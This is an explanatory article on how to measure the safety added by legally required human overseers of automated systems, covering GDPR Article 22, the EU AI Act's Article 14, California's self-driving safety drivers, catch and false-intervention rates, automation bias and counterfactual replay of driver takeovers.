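# Measuring how much safety a legally required human overseer adds

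## Which laws require a human overseer, and what the human is meant to do

A company that wants to run self-driving cars in California has to start with a person in the driver's seat. This safety driver watches the road and the car, and takes the wheel when the car seems about to do something dangerous. The current rules date from 28 April 2026, and the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out the stages: testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and then applying for commercial service. A light vehicle must complete 50,000 test miles at each testing stage, and a heavy one 500,000. Without a safety driver in the first stage, the car might have had some crashes that the driver prevented. In other cases it would have corrected itself, and sometimes the driver may have made matters worse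 by taking the wheel. The safety that the driver added is the difference between the drive that took place and the same drive without a safety driver, which never took place.

The safety driver is an overseer, meaning a person whom the law requires to monitor, check or approve the work of a machine or another worker, with power to change the result. The mandate is the legal rule that requires the overseer. A company may meet a mandate by employing somebody who pays no attention, and may also employ somebody careful to do the same work where no law requires it. Mandates are common. Ben Green's survey of rules for government algorithms covered 41 oversight policies, and some older mandates concern people rather than machines, such as US rules on the supervision of nurse anaesthetists and on the size of train crews.

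### Three arrangements

Some laws require a person to take part in each decision. Article 22 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A bank may let software score a loan application, but a person must generally make any decision to refuse it. The article allows fully automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by another law, or made with the applicant's explicit consent. Where the bank relies on contract or consent, the applicant can still contest the decision, give their point of view and demand that a human step in. In those cases, the human gets involved only after the decision, and only if the applicant complains.

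*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the GDPR's Article 22 limits on fully automated decisions to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour on automated processing alone. European data protection authorities said in 2017 that human involvement must be meaningful and that the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the result. A reviewer who signs off every score therefore does not take the decision outside Article 22. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if the lender who receives it "draws strongly" on it.

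In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The French regulator, the CNIL, worked with the Dutch authority, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) gives the reason for the fine as a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber disagrees. Sterling reported for Reuters, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that the company would appeal and that it said its policies include human reviews. Under Article 22, a lack of human involvement is enough for a breach, so the authority did not have to show how many deactivations a reviewer would have reversed. The fine is therefore evidence about compliance, but it doesn't show how many drivers lost work through a mistake that a human would have caught.

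Article 22 may yet change. The European Commission has proposed rewriting it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that includes amendments to the GDPR. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) still described the package as a proposal on 17 November 2026. A draft compromise among the member states appears to have dropped the rewrite, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a European network of digital-rights groups. The United Kingdom has already loosened its version. Since 5 February 2026, as Rijo notes, it has permitted significant automated decisions subject to safeguards, except where they involve sensitive data such as health records.

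California's safety driver watches the car and steps in when necessary. The car acts unless the driver stops it, whereas under an approval rule nothing should happen until a person agrees. An approval rule also gives researchers a record of every case, including those where the reviewer agreed. By contrast, if a safety driver does nothing for twenty miles, the car may have driven well, or it may have made a mistake that the driver missed and other road users happened to compensate for. Interventions do leave a record, though what companies must report about them is changing under the 2026 rules. California also treats the safety driver as temporary, and a company with enough miles and the required permits may remove the driver.

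The European Union's 2024 AI Act extends the duty to monitor and intervene to "high-risk" AI systems. These include software for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a stop button or similar control. They must also be able to "remain aware" that they may tend to over-rely on the system, though a person can be aware of this tendency and still give in to it. These requirements cover what overseers must be equipped to do, and Article 14 doesn't set a share of errors they must catch.

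The same article also sets a rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that matches a face in a camera image against a database. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. These areas include many of the settings where a false match would do the most damage. The second verifier adds little protection if both people study the same blurred image and are misled by the same resemblance.

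Article 14 does not yet apply to any system, so there are no results under it to study. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national enforcement bodies were running late. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products of Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Because the rules will cover some systems later than others and exempt some older ones, researchers may eventually be able to compare similar systems inside and outside the rules.

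### Catches, misses and false interventions

In all three arrangements, the overseer faces an output that is right or wrong, and either changes it or leaves it. A made-up example can illustrate the terms. A loan officer reviews 1,000 automated decisions, 50 of which are wrong.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Catch | The overseer notices a wrong output and corrects it in time | The officer sees that the software misread an applicant's income, and reverses the refusal |
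| Miss | The overseer lets a wrong output through | The officer signs the same refusal |
| False intervention | The overseer changes an output that was correct | The officer turns down an applicant whom the software had rightly approved |
| Sensitivity | The share of wrong outputs that the overseer recognises as wrong | The officer spots 40 of the 50 wrong decisions: 80% |
| Specificity | The share of correct outputs that the overseer leaves alone | The officer leaves 931 of the 950 correct decisions alone: 98% |
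| Automation bias | The tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking | The officer would have noticed the income error in a paper file, but trusts the score and passes it |

This officer makes 59 changes, of which 40 are catches and 19 are false interventions. A log of only these changes would make the officer look busier and more useful than the full count does. Neither sensitivity nor specificity is enough alone, because an officer who reversed every decision would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero, and one who approved every decision would have the reverse.

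Sensitivity concerns whether an overseer recognises an error, but catching the error also requires correcting it in time. This difference matters when the work is physical or fast. For example, a safety driver who sees a cyclist but brakes too late has recognised the error without catching it. Automation bias differs from lack of skill, because a biased overseer could have found the error if the machine had made no suggestion. It is also hard to identify from a log, because an overseer who accepts 99% of outputs may be deferring to the machine, or may be carefully checking a machine that is right 99% of the time.

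### When an overseer can help

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) draws on computer science, psychology, philosophy and law to try to state the conditions under which a human overseer reduces harm. It defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks. It judges the effectiveness of oversight by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm, which is a stricter standard than having a qualified person present who can stop the system.

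They distinguish three levels of ambition. In a handover, the human takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, so they must know what is going on at that moment. In error detection, the human identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the most demanding level, the human corrects bad outputs and leaves good ones alone, well enough that human and machine together do better than either would separately. Synergy therefore needs high specificity as well as high sensitivity.

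Gaube and colleagues say that error detection succeeds only if the errors are detectable, the overseer is capable of identifying them, and the available intervention works. A loan officer who sees only a score, and none of the data behind it, cannot spot the misread income, however experienced they are. An officer who has the file but lacks the training or the time will miss the error. Finding the error does not help the applicant if the officer cannot reverse the refusal.

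Some errors can't be detected in any single case. If a lending model refuses women slightly too often, each refusal may look reasonable, and the pattern will emerge only when someone studies thousands of decisions together. The framework therefore adds two layers to real-time oversight. Systemic oversight examines the system's behaviour over longer periods and may lead to retraining, while compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. Approvers, safety drivers and biometric verifiers all work in the real-time layer, so counting the errors they catch will miss those that only the other layers could find.

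The framework is a proposal from expert discussion, and its conditions have not themselves been tested. Gaube and colleagues write that the conditions for effective oversight "are yet to be understood". More material exists on how oversight fails. In September 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which enforces data protection rules inside the EU's own institutions, disputed a series of common assumptions about overseers, giving an example against each. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) is an analysis rather than an experiment, and some of its examples are stronger evidence than others.

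Two of the assumptions are that the machine will operate in the conditions its designers expected and that it will hand over to a human when it meets something unusual. The EDPS disputes the first by citing a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky. It disputes the second by citing a Babylon Health symptom checker, used alongside a British general-practice service, that failed to recognise serious conditions such as heart attacks. A system may even register high uncertainty and carry on if nobody has built a mechanism for calling a person, so an overseer who waits for an alert will not get one.

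Another assumption is that automation does not change human judgment. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment, published in the journal *Radiology*, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, even among experienced readers. This is direct evidence of automation bias, and it means that an overseer's accuracy when working alone is a poor guide to their accuracy when using an AI system.

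The EDPS also rejects the idea that a decision stops being automated once a human supervises it. Its example is a risk tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects by their likelihood of reoffending. Officers kept the final say but frequently followed the tool. This is weaker evidence than the mammogram study, because officers would also frequently agree with the tool if it was often right. To distinguish deference from independent agreement, a researcher would need to know what the officers would have decided without the tool.

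Overseers may also lack the authority people assume they have. They may fear the consequences of overriding a recommendation that later proves correct, or feel unqualified to challenge it. Sometimes they have no power to intervene. When the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the external advisory group could not change how the algorithm was applied. The last assumption is that people and machines together outperform either alone. The EDPS's counterexample is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down before two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. The EDPS calls this overreliance, but in its own account the pilots distrusted the software and, with poor training and little information about it, struggled to override it. The case better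 fits the framework's third condition, because the pilots could tell that something was wrong but their intervention failed.

Lawmakers require overseers for two different purposes. One is to catch errors, which prevents harm in the case at hand. The other is accountability, which means that the overseer answers for the decision, gives reasons for it and offers the person affected a route to redress. The stated aim of Article 14 of the AI Act is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which is mostly about catching errors. Rijo describes the purpose of the GDPR's Article 22 as keeping a human answerable. An overseer can serve one purpose and fail at the other. For example, a reviewer who upholds every deactivation of a driver's account catches no errors, but may still give the driver reasons and a decision to appeal against.

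## What the marginal contribution is and how to calculate it

When the loan officer reverses a mistaken refusal, the applicant has two possible outcomes, the approval and the refusal that would have stood without the officer's review. Statisticians call these potential outcomes, and they call the one that did not happen the counterfactual.

H₁ is the harm that would occur in a case with the overseer, and H₀ is the harm that would occur in the same case without the overseer. Both include the effects of anything else that would differ between the two situations. The overseer's marginal contribution is the average of H₀ − H₁ across all cases. It is negative if the overseer causes more harm than they prevent.

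Nobody can observe both H₀ and H₁ in one case, but random assignment lets researchers estimate the average difference. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge deciding on cash bail saw an algorithm's risk scores in a random subset of hearings. If the judge requires bail, nobody learns how the defendant would have behaved without it (the selective labels problem), so the judge's own error rate stays unknown. Researchers can still calculate how much the scores change that error rate, because random assignment makes the share of defendants who would have offended about equal in the two groups, and this unknown share cancels in the subtraction. They can estimate the judge's marginal contribution over the algorithm only as a range, because the algorithm alone didn't decide any of the cases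 in the trial.

### Errors caught and errors created

A simple formula covers cases where each output is either right or wrong. It needs three rates:

- p, the system's error rate, is the share of outputs that are wrong before the overseer sees them.
- c, the catch rate, is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer corrects in time.
- f, the false-intervention rate, is the share of correct outputs that the overseer changes.

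Without the overseer, the error rate is p. With the overseer, the errors that remain are the misses, p × (1 − c), plus the errors that the overseer creates, (1 − p) × f. Subtracting one total from the other gives:

Net errors prevented per case = p × c − (1 − p) × f

Some models leave out the second term. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, assume that a person checking an AI system either corrects its error or lets it through, and never spoils a correct output. Under that assumption an overseer can be useless but can't be harmful. With f in the formula, the answer can change sign. Take an overseer who catches 30% of errors and wrongly changes 0.2% of correct outputs, and give them 100,000 decisions from each of two systems:

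| | System wrong 1% of the time | System wrong 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without the overseer | 1,000 | 100 |
| Errors caught | 300 | 30 |
| Errors created | 198 | 200 |
| Errors with the overseer | 898 | 270 |
| Net errors prevented | 102 | −170 |

The overseer behaves identically in both columns. With the better system, they have a tenth as many errors to catch and slightly more correct outputs to spoil. They catch as many errors as they introduce when p × c = (1 − p) × f, so the break-even error rate is p = f/(c + f). Here that is 0.002/0.302, or about 0.66%. If the system errs less often than this, the overseer introduces more errors than they catch.

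Overseers can notice an error without correcting it. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in AI ratings of teaching videos and showed them to experts, who disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. But the experts revised their own ratings only slightly more often after seeing a wrong AI rating (21%) than after seeing a correct one (17%). If c were really 44% and f were really 10%, the break-even error rate would be 18.5%. These ratings were low-stakes, and overseers in a hospital or a car may behave differently.

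So far we have treated missed errors and false interventions as equally harmful. If a missed error does harm M and a false intervention does harm F, the net harm prevented per case is p × c × M − (1 − p) × f × F. Suppose a missed error is ten times as harmful as a false intervention, as it might be if the overseer is checking for a disease and a false intervention only means another test. The break-even error rate in the example then falls from 0.66% to about 0.07%. If the false intervention is ten times as harmful instead, the break-even rate rises to 6.25%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) assigns benefits and losses to all four possible results of a check, and points out that a test that scores only the errors caught rewards overseers for being suspicious.

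Giving every error the same weight may still mislead, because overseers may find minor errors easier to catch than serious ones. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 errors do one unit of harm each and the other 100 do fifty units each, for a total of 5,900 units. An overseer who catches 300 of the minor errors and none of the serious ones has a catch rate of 30% but prevents about 5% of the harm.

Oversight also takes time. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) proposes reporting a break-even defect cost, the price per error at which a trade between time and errors breaks even. If our overseer spends five minutes on each decision, overseeing 100,000 decisions takes about 8,300 hours and prevents a net 102 errors, or about 82 hours of work for each error prevented. That may be worthwhile if the errors are missed cancers, but surely not if they are misspelt addresses.

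### Why the rates move as errors become rarer

The table holds c and f fixed while p falls tenfold, and a real overseer would probably change too. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study this kind of judgment, separates two things that c and f mix together. One is sensitivity in a technical sense, d′, which measures how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones. The other is the criterion, which is how much evidence they require before they act. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the standard formulas:

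d′ = z(c) − z(f)

criterion = −½ × [z(c) + z(f)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a normal curve. For our overseer d′ is about 2.35.

An overseer who wants to minimize errors should require stronger evidence before overriding an output when errors are rarer. If missing an error and creating one are equally harmful, the evidence should be at least (1 − p)/p times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one, which is 99 times at an error rate of 1% and 999 times at 0.1%. With the same d′ and this ideal criterion, our overseer would catch about 219 errors and create 87 on the first system, and catch about four and create two on the second. An ideal overseer never does net harm, since they could always choose to do nothing, but they contribute almost nothing on a very reliable system.

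People do shift in this direction. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched images for targets such as tumours, weapons or letters. People became much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rarer. The average shift in criterion was 1.8 on a standardised scale where 0.8 counts as large, and there was no reliable change in sensitivity. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a well-known experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

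The true shift may be smaller than 1.8, because the smaller studies in the meta-analysis tended to report larger effects. The shift was also greater when participants learned after every trial whether they were right, feedback that few overseers get at work. Most of the low-prevalence conditions had targets in 2–5% of images, so there is little evidence for systems that err once in a thousand cases.

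What happens to f is less clear. Caruso and colleagues say false alarms typically fall as targets become rarer, which would offset part of the −170 in the table. But *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* found more misses with no change in false alarms, though false alarms may have been too few already to fall much. In some classification tasks without feedback, people even widen a category as its members become rarer, and begin to include cases they would previously have excluded. If c fell from 30% to 20% and f stayed the same, our overseer's contribution on the 1% system would shrink from 102 errors to two.

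Overseers may also choose to check less when errors are rarer. In Lijo's model, a worker weighs the minutes spent checking a draft against the time lost if an error gets through. In his example, an error takes five minutes on average to find if there is one, ten minutes to repair, and ten hours to deal with if it escapes. The worker should stop checking when fewer than 0.85% of drafts are wrong. Under the model, the worker catches about 92% of errors when 10% of drafts are wrong, 58% when 2% are, 15% when 1% are, and none below the threshold. This threshold is where checking stops saving time, whereas the 0.66% above is where the overseer starts to create more errors than they catch.

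The worker's belief about the error rate also matters. Lijo tested this on AI reviewers that checked briefs containing figures from company filings. When he told them that errors were ten times rarer than they really were, they checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. Human reviewers may respond less sharply, but the same logic applies to them.

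Pay can make matters worse. If an employer pays a bonus for each correct final output, extra checking earns the reviewer money only when the AI system was wrong, so the expected reward for effort is proportional to p, the probability of an error. If errors become ten times rarer, the bonus must be about ten times larger to get the same effort. Yin and colleagues prove that the required payment grows at least in proportion to 1/p for schemes of this kind, and that under any scheme based only on the accuracy of the outputs, it still grows without limit as p approaches zero. They propose planting errors and paying reviewers for catching them.

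*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that long use of AI systems wears down the abilities that oversight depends on, so c measured in an overseer's first month may be too high for their third year. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* suggests that people change correct outputs partly because they feel a need to contribute, and that they underestimate how accurate the system is. Both tendencies would keep f from falling when p is low. Estimates of c and f are therefore reliable only under the working conditions in which they were measured, and near the same error rate.

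### Four quantities that differ from the marginal contribution

**The number of interventions** is the easiest figure to collect. In the table, the overseer changes 498 outputs on the first system and 230 on the second, but 200 of those 230 changes made things worse. In Dane County, the judge decided against the algorithm's recommendation in just over 30% of the hearings where the judge had not seen it. We can't tell from that figure alone whether the judge did better or worse than the algorithm. Ben-Michael and colleagues found, in interim data, that the algorithm alone would have misclassified more defendants than the judge did, for both missed court dates and new violent crime.

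**The overseer's accuracy when working alone** is a poor substitute for their marginal contribution, though ordinary exams and performance records measure it. Suppose a reviewer is right 95% of the time and oversees software that makes yes-or-no decisions with 99% accuracy. If the reviewer reverses every decision they disagree with, the final decision is always their own, and the error rate rises from 1% to 5%. A less accurate reviewer who intervened only when very sure could do more good.

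Seeing the machine's answer also changes people's judgment, as it did for the radiologists reading mammograms. In an experiment from *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. Showing them the model's two leading answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the model got right. On the questions it got wrong, which are the ones an overseer is needed for, the gain was 5.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance, and people adopted the wrong answer more often than not.

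A related benchmark is whether people and machines together do better than the better of the two alone. *Humanwashing* (2026) reports a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, which found that combinations did worse than this benchmark on average, but better than it where the AI system had not outperformed people. The marginal contribution compares the combination with the machine alone. The two benchmarks are the same if the machine is better than the person. If the person is better, the pair may do worse than the person but still better than the machine, in which case the overseer's contribution is positive.

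**The safety of the whole system** can improve while the overseer's contribution gets worse. With the overseer present, the more reliable system in the table makes 270 errors and the other makes 898, so anyone affected by the decisions should prefer the more reliable one. They should also prefer that system without the overseer, because it would then make only 100 errors. Total harm also depends on the number of cases. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency whose error rate halves because of better screening, while AI-assisted development triples the applications it receives. Harmful approvals still rise by half. To find the overseer's effect on total harm, the per-case contribution has to be multiplied by the number of cases, but a reviewer with three times the work may not keep the same catch rate.

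**The effect of the mandate** is the change in harm that the law causes. Many organisations would employ an overseer anyway and some will ignore the law, so it adds oversight in only some cases. If employers already review 80% of 100,000 decisions and a new law raises that to 95%, the law adds review to 15,000 decisions. If review prevents 102 errors per 100,000 decisions, the law prevents about 15. The true number may be lower, because employers who hire reviewers only to comply may not choose them carefully or give them enough time. Researchers who compare harm before and after a law that few employers follow may find little change, even if the overseers are good.

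A mandate can also change which systems organisations use. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon modelled how the cost of keeping reviewers vigilant rises as errors become rarer. Organisations may respond by delaying better AI tools or preferring less reliable ones that keep people engaged, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. Any harm from keeping a worse system is part of the mandate's effect, but a count of the errors overseers catch would not include it.

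### When removing the overseer changes something else

The formula assumes that the same outputs would have reached the world if the overseer had been absent. The definition is broader, because it compares each situation with everything else as it would then be. The two can disagree, as these made-up cases show, each with 100,000 decisions:

| Situation | Errors without the overseer | Errors with the overseer | Marginal contribution |
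|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | 1,000 | 898 | 102 |
| Designers would take more care without an overseer | 800 | 898 | −98 |
| The overseer deters misconduct and never intervenes | 1,200 | 1,000 | 200 |
| An automatic check would replace the overseer | 920 | 898 | 22 |

In the second row, designers release a system that is wrong 1% of the time because they know that somebody will check the outputs. Without an overseer, they would have kept working until it was wrong 0.8% of the time. The overseer still catches 300 errors and creates 198, so the formula gives 102, but people would have been safer if the company had never relied on an overseer. Operators can adapt in the same way. For example, clerks may enter applicants' incomes less carefully because an officer will look at the file later.

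Both numbers are correct, but they apply to different questions. If the officer is ill next Tuesday, the software will be the same as on Monday, so there will be 102 more errors per 100,000 decisions that day. If lawmakers are deciding whether to require officers for the next ten years, designers have time to respond, so the relevant figure is −98. We would need data to know how often designers take less care, and how much less. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control and shift blame for failures from designers to overseers. That gives designers a motive to take less care, but doesn't show how far p rises. The motive is probably weaker where the overseer is temporary, as in California, because a company that hopes to remove its safety drivers will have to fix the car's errors anyway.

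Deterrence, by contrast, makes the formula understate the supervisor's contribution. Suppose workers would mishandle 1,200 cases if nobody were watching, but only 1,000 because a supervisor might look. If the supervisor never changes anything, the intervention log is empty and the formula gives zero, even though the supervisor prevents 200 errors. Oversight can't deter software, but it may deter the people around it, including applicants who would otherwise lie about their income.

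Deterrence also limits how researchers can run an experiment. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that the algorithm's recommendation affects the outcome only through the judge's decision, and note that this assumption fails if the judge tells the defendant about the recommendation and the defendant then behaves differently. A similar assumption fails whenever the prospect of review changes how workers behave. If an employer secretly picks half of finished cases for review, the workers will be equally careful with both halves, so comparing the halves won't measure the deterrent effect. To measure it, the employer would have to announce that some offices or months will have no review, and compare those with the rest.

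In the last row, the company would install an automatic check if it lost its overseer. The check would catch 80 of the 1,000 errors and create none, so the overseer's contribution is only 22, even though they catch exactly what they caught before. This is the right figure if the check would replace the overseer. A lawmaker choosing between the two safeguards should compare each with having neither, which gives 102 for the overseer and 80 for the check. The total for using both could be well below 182, because the two may catch the same errors.

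A marginal contribution is therefore meaningful only with a description of what would happen without the overseer. "Compared with no oversight" is too vague, because it could describe any of the four rows.

### Why rare harms defeat simple comparisons

Subtracting the harm counted with an overseer from the harm counted without one measures the overseer's marginal contribution, unless the harm is rare. Suppose a self-driving car with a safety driver covers 50,000 miles, the distance California requires of a light vehicle at each testing stage, and has no crashes. The true crash rate could still be well above zero. If the chance of a crash in each mile is r, the chance of none in n miles is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. By the resulting "rule of three", the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the event rate is 3/n after no events in n trials. *Systematic reviews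 of adverse effects* recommends this rule for medical studies that record no cases of a suspected side effect, and also advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked.

For the car, the upper limit is 3/50,000, or one crash in about 16,700 miles. The limit applies to the car and the safety driver together, so it doesn't show what the car would have done alone. If the car then drove another 50,000 miles without a safety driver and didn't crash, the limit would be the same, and the safety driver might still be preventing many crashes, causing some, or making no difference. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* likewise finds it difficult to compare interventions using the rule.

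Under the rule, Lijo's worker should stop checking once fewer than 0.85% of drafts are wrong. To be 95% confident that the error rate is that low, somebody would have to audit 352 drafts and find no errors.

Even when harms do occur, it takes many cases to detect a modest reduction. Suppose that one case in 1,000 ends in harm without an overseer, and that the overseer cuts this by 10%, to 0.9 in 1,000. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, with a two-sided test that gives a false positive 5% of the time. A common shortcut for the number of cases needed in each arm of the trial is:

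n = 16 × r × (1 − r) / d²

Here r is the risk without the overseer and d is the difference in risk. If r = 0.001 and d = 0.0001, each arm needs about 1.6 million cases. This shortcut uses the higher risk for both arms. The fuller formula in *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample-size calculations, uses each arm's own risk and gives about 1.5 million. Either way, the trial needs around three million cases, and the result would depend on a difference of about 150 harms, with about 1,490 in the arm without the overseer and 1,340 in the arm with one.

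The number of cases needed depends heavily on both the risk and the size of the effect. Detecting a 10% cut in a harm that occurs in one case in 10,000 would take about 16 million cases per arm. If the overseer halved the original 1-in-1,000 risk, 47,000 per arm would be enough. Detecting the effect of our overseer on the 1% system, who reduces 1,000 errors to 898, would take about 142,000 decisions per arm.

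Approval rules allow an easier method because they leave a record of every case. If removing the overseer would change nothing else, the machine's output is the counterfactual, and it differs from the final decision only where the overseer intervened. For yes-or-no decisions, researchers need only establish who was right in those cases, then subtract the errors the overseer introduced from the errors the overseer corrected. In our example, about 60% of the changes are improvements. Distinguishing that from an even split takes roughly 185 changed decisions, and the overseer would need to review about 37,000 cases to make that many changes.

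The method doesn't give the catch rate, since nobody has examined the errors that the overseer let through. It would also miss deterrence and designers' carelessness, because neither shows up as a changed decision. It is hard to apply to a safety driver because once the driver has taken the wheel, the record no longer shows what the car would have done.

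## What driver takeovers show about prevented crashes

When a safety driver prevents a crash, nothing appears in the accident statistics, but the car's log records the takeover. Any switch from automated to manual driving is a disengagement, whether the driver or the car's system starts it. A driver may take over to end a shift, to get round a parked delivery van, or because the car is heading for a cyclist. Only the last might have prevented a crash, and even then the car might have braked in time by itself, or the cyclist might have swerved. Some takeovers make a crash milder without preventing it. A count of disengagements also can't show when a driver should have taken over sooner, as in the 2018 Uber test in Tempe, Arizona, that killed a pedestrian.

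### California's disengagement reports

California required companies to report disengagements from 2014. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, defined them more narrowly than the definition above. A company had to report a disengagement if the technology detected its own failure, or if safety required the test driver to take immediate manual control. Each year, the company listed every such disengagement with the type of road, who or what initiated it, and a plain description of the cause, and reported how many miles each car had driven in autonomous mode each month. The rule did not require companies to say what would have happened if the driver had done nothing.

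Google's early report under this rule separated disengagements the software started from those the driver started. When the software detected a failure, it alerted the driver with sounds and lights, and Automotive Fleet reports that drivers took an average of 0.84 seconds to respond. Disengagements the driver started depend on the driver's own judgment that something is wrong, so they vary with how cautious the driver is.

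People often treat miles driven per disengagement as a safety score. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, pointed out that this figure fell from 2,044 in 2024 to 646 in 2025 for Nuro, which supplies self-driving technology for an Uber service. Nuro's cars may have become worse or moved to busier streets, or Nuro may have told its drivers to step in sooner.

Takeover rates can be misleading. Suppose two companies run identical cars, each of which would crash once in 100,000 miles if left alone. One company tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, and they do so every 500 miles. The other tells its drivers to wait until they are sure they need to, and they take over every 5,000 miles. The first company looks worse because its takeover rate is ten times higher, although its drivers probably prevent more crashes.

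The reports also cover only part of each company's driving. They leave out private roads, other states, simulations, and commercial services running under a deployment permit, so a company could do its hardest testing in Arizona and report a low takeover rate in California. Tesla has had nothing to report because it logged no autonomous test miles on California's public roads for six years in a row, according to Goytia (2026) in *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles*. The most recent reports cover more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025, and the California DMV warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) that the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

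### What California changed in April 2026

The new regulations replaced disengagement reports with several narrower ones. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says that disengagements often happen for discretionary or routine reasons and are no longer the most meaningful measure of safety. Companies had made the same argument in their comments on the draft. The department gave them 120 days after the regulations took effect to start the new reports, so the deadline is late August 2026 if the period began on 28 April.

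| | Old rule | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers by a safety driver | All those that followed a detected failure or that safety required | Only those in response to a system failure |
| How often companies report takeovers | Every year | Every month |
| Driverless cars stuck in a traffic lane | No separate report | A report if somebody has to retrieve the car or drive it away, in person or remotely |
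| Hard braking by a car under test | No report | A report if the car loses at least 3 metres per second of speed in autonomous mode, braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more |

Companies must also report their mileage every month, and they must pass on the notices that police can now issue for traffic violations.

The new rules define a system failure as a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. The DMV contrasts this with the old rule, which it says covered "any deactivation of autonomous mode". The old rule's actual text was narrower, though companies had to decide for themselves which takeovers were necessary for safety.

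The new reports may suit the DMV's purpose of finding unreliable cars, but they are less useful for measuring what safety drivers contribute. Suppose the software is working as designed but misjudges where a cyclist is going, and the driver takes over by braking and avoids a crash. It isn't obvious that this counts as a malfunction or degradation, and if the company decides that it doesn't, the takeover doesn't go into the monthly report. It probably wouldn't appear in the braking report either, since that covers braking in autonomous mode.

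### Replaying the drive without the takeover

To find out whether a takeover prevented a crash, somebody has to estimate what the car would have done next. Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, did this for its test driving around Phoenix, Arizona. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe the method. The researchers, all from Waymo, worked through these steps for each disengagement:

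1. They loaded the software version that had been driving into a simulator, and gave it the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, together with the recorded sensor data. The software then drove on for a few seconds as though nobody had intervened.
2. They checked whether the simulated car ever overlapped with another road user. At this stage, the other road users moved exactly as they had in reality.
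3. If there was an overlap, they replaced the other road user's recorded movement with a model of how a person would have braked or swerved in response to the simulated car.
4. If the two still touched, they graded the severity of the contact from what the car hit, the speed and the angle. The scale runs from S0, where they expected no injury, to S3, where critical injuries were possible.

The third step accounts for how other people would have reacted to what the car did. Schwall and colleagues describe a car that slows for a pedestrian near a crossing. The safety driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over, and resumes speed, so the driver behind never needs to brake. In the replay, the car keeps slowing and the recorded vehicle behind drives through it. A real driver would almost certainly have slowed down too.

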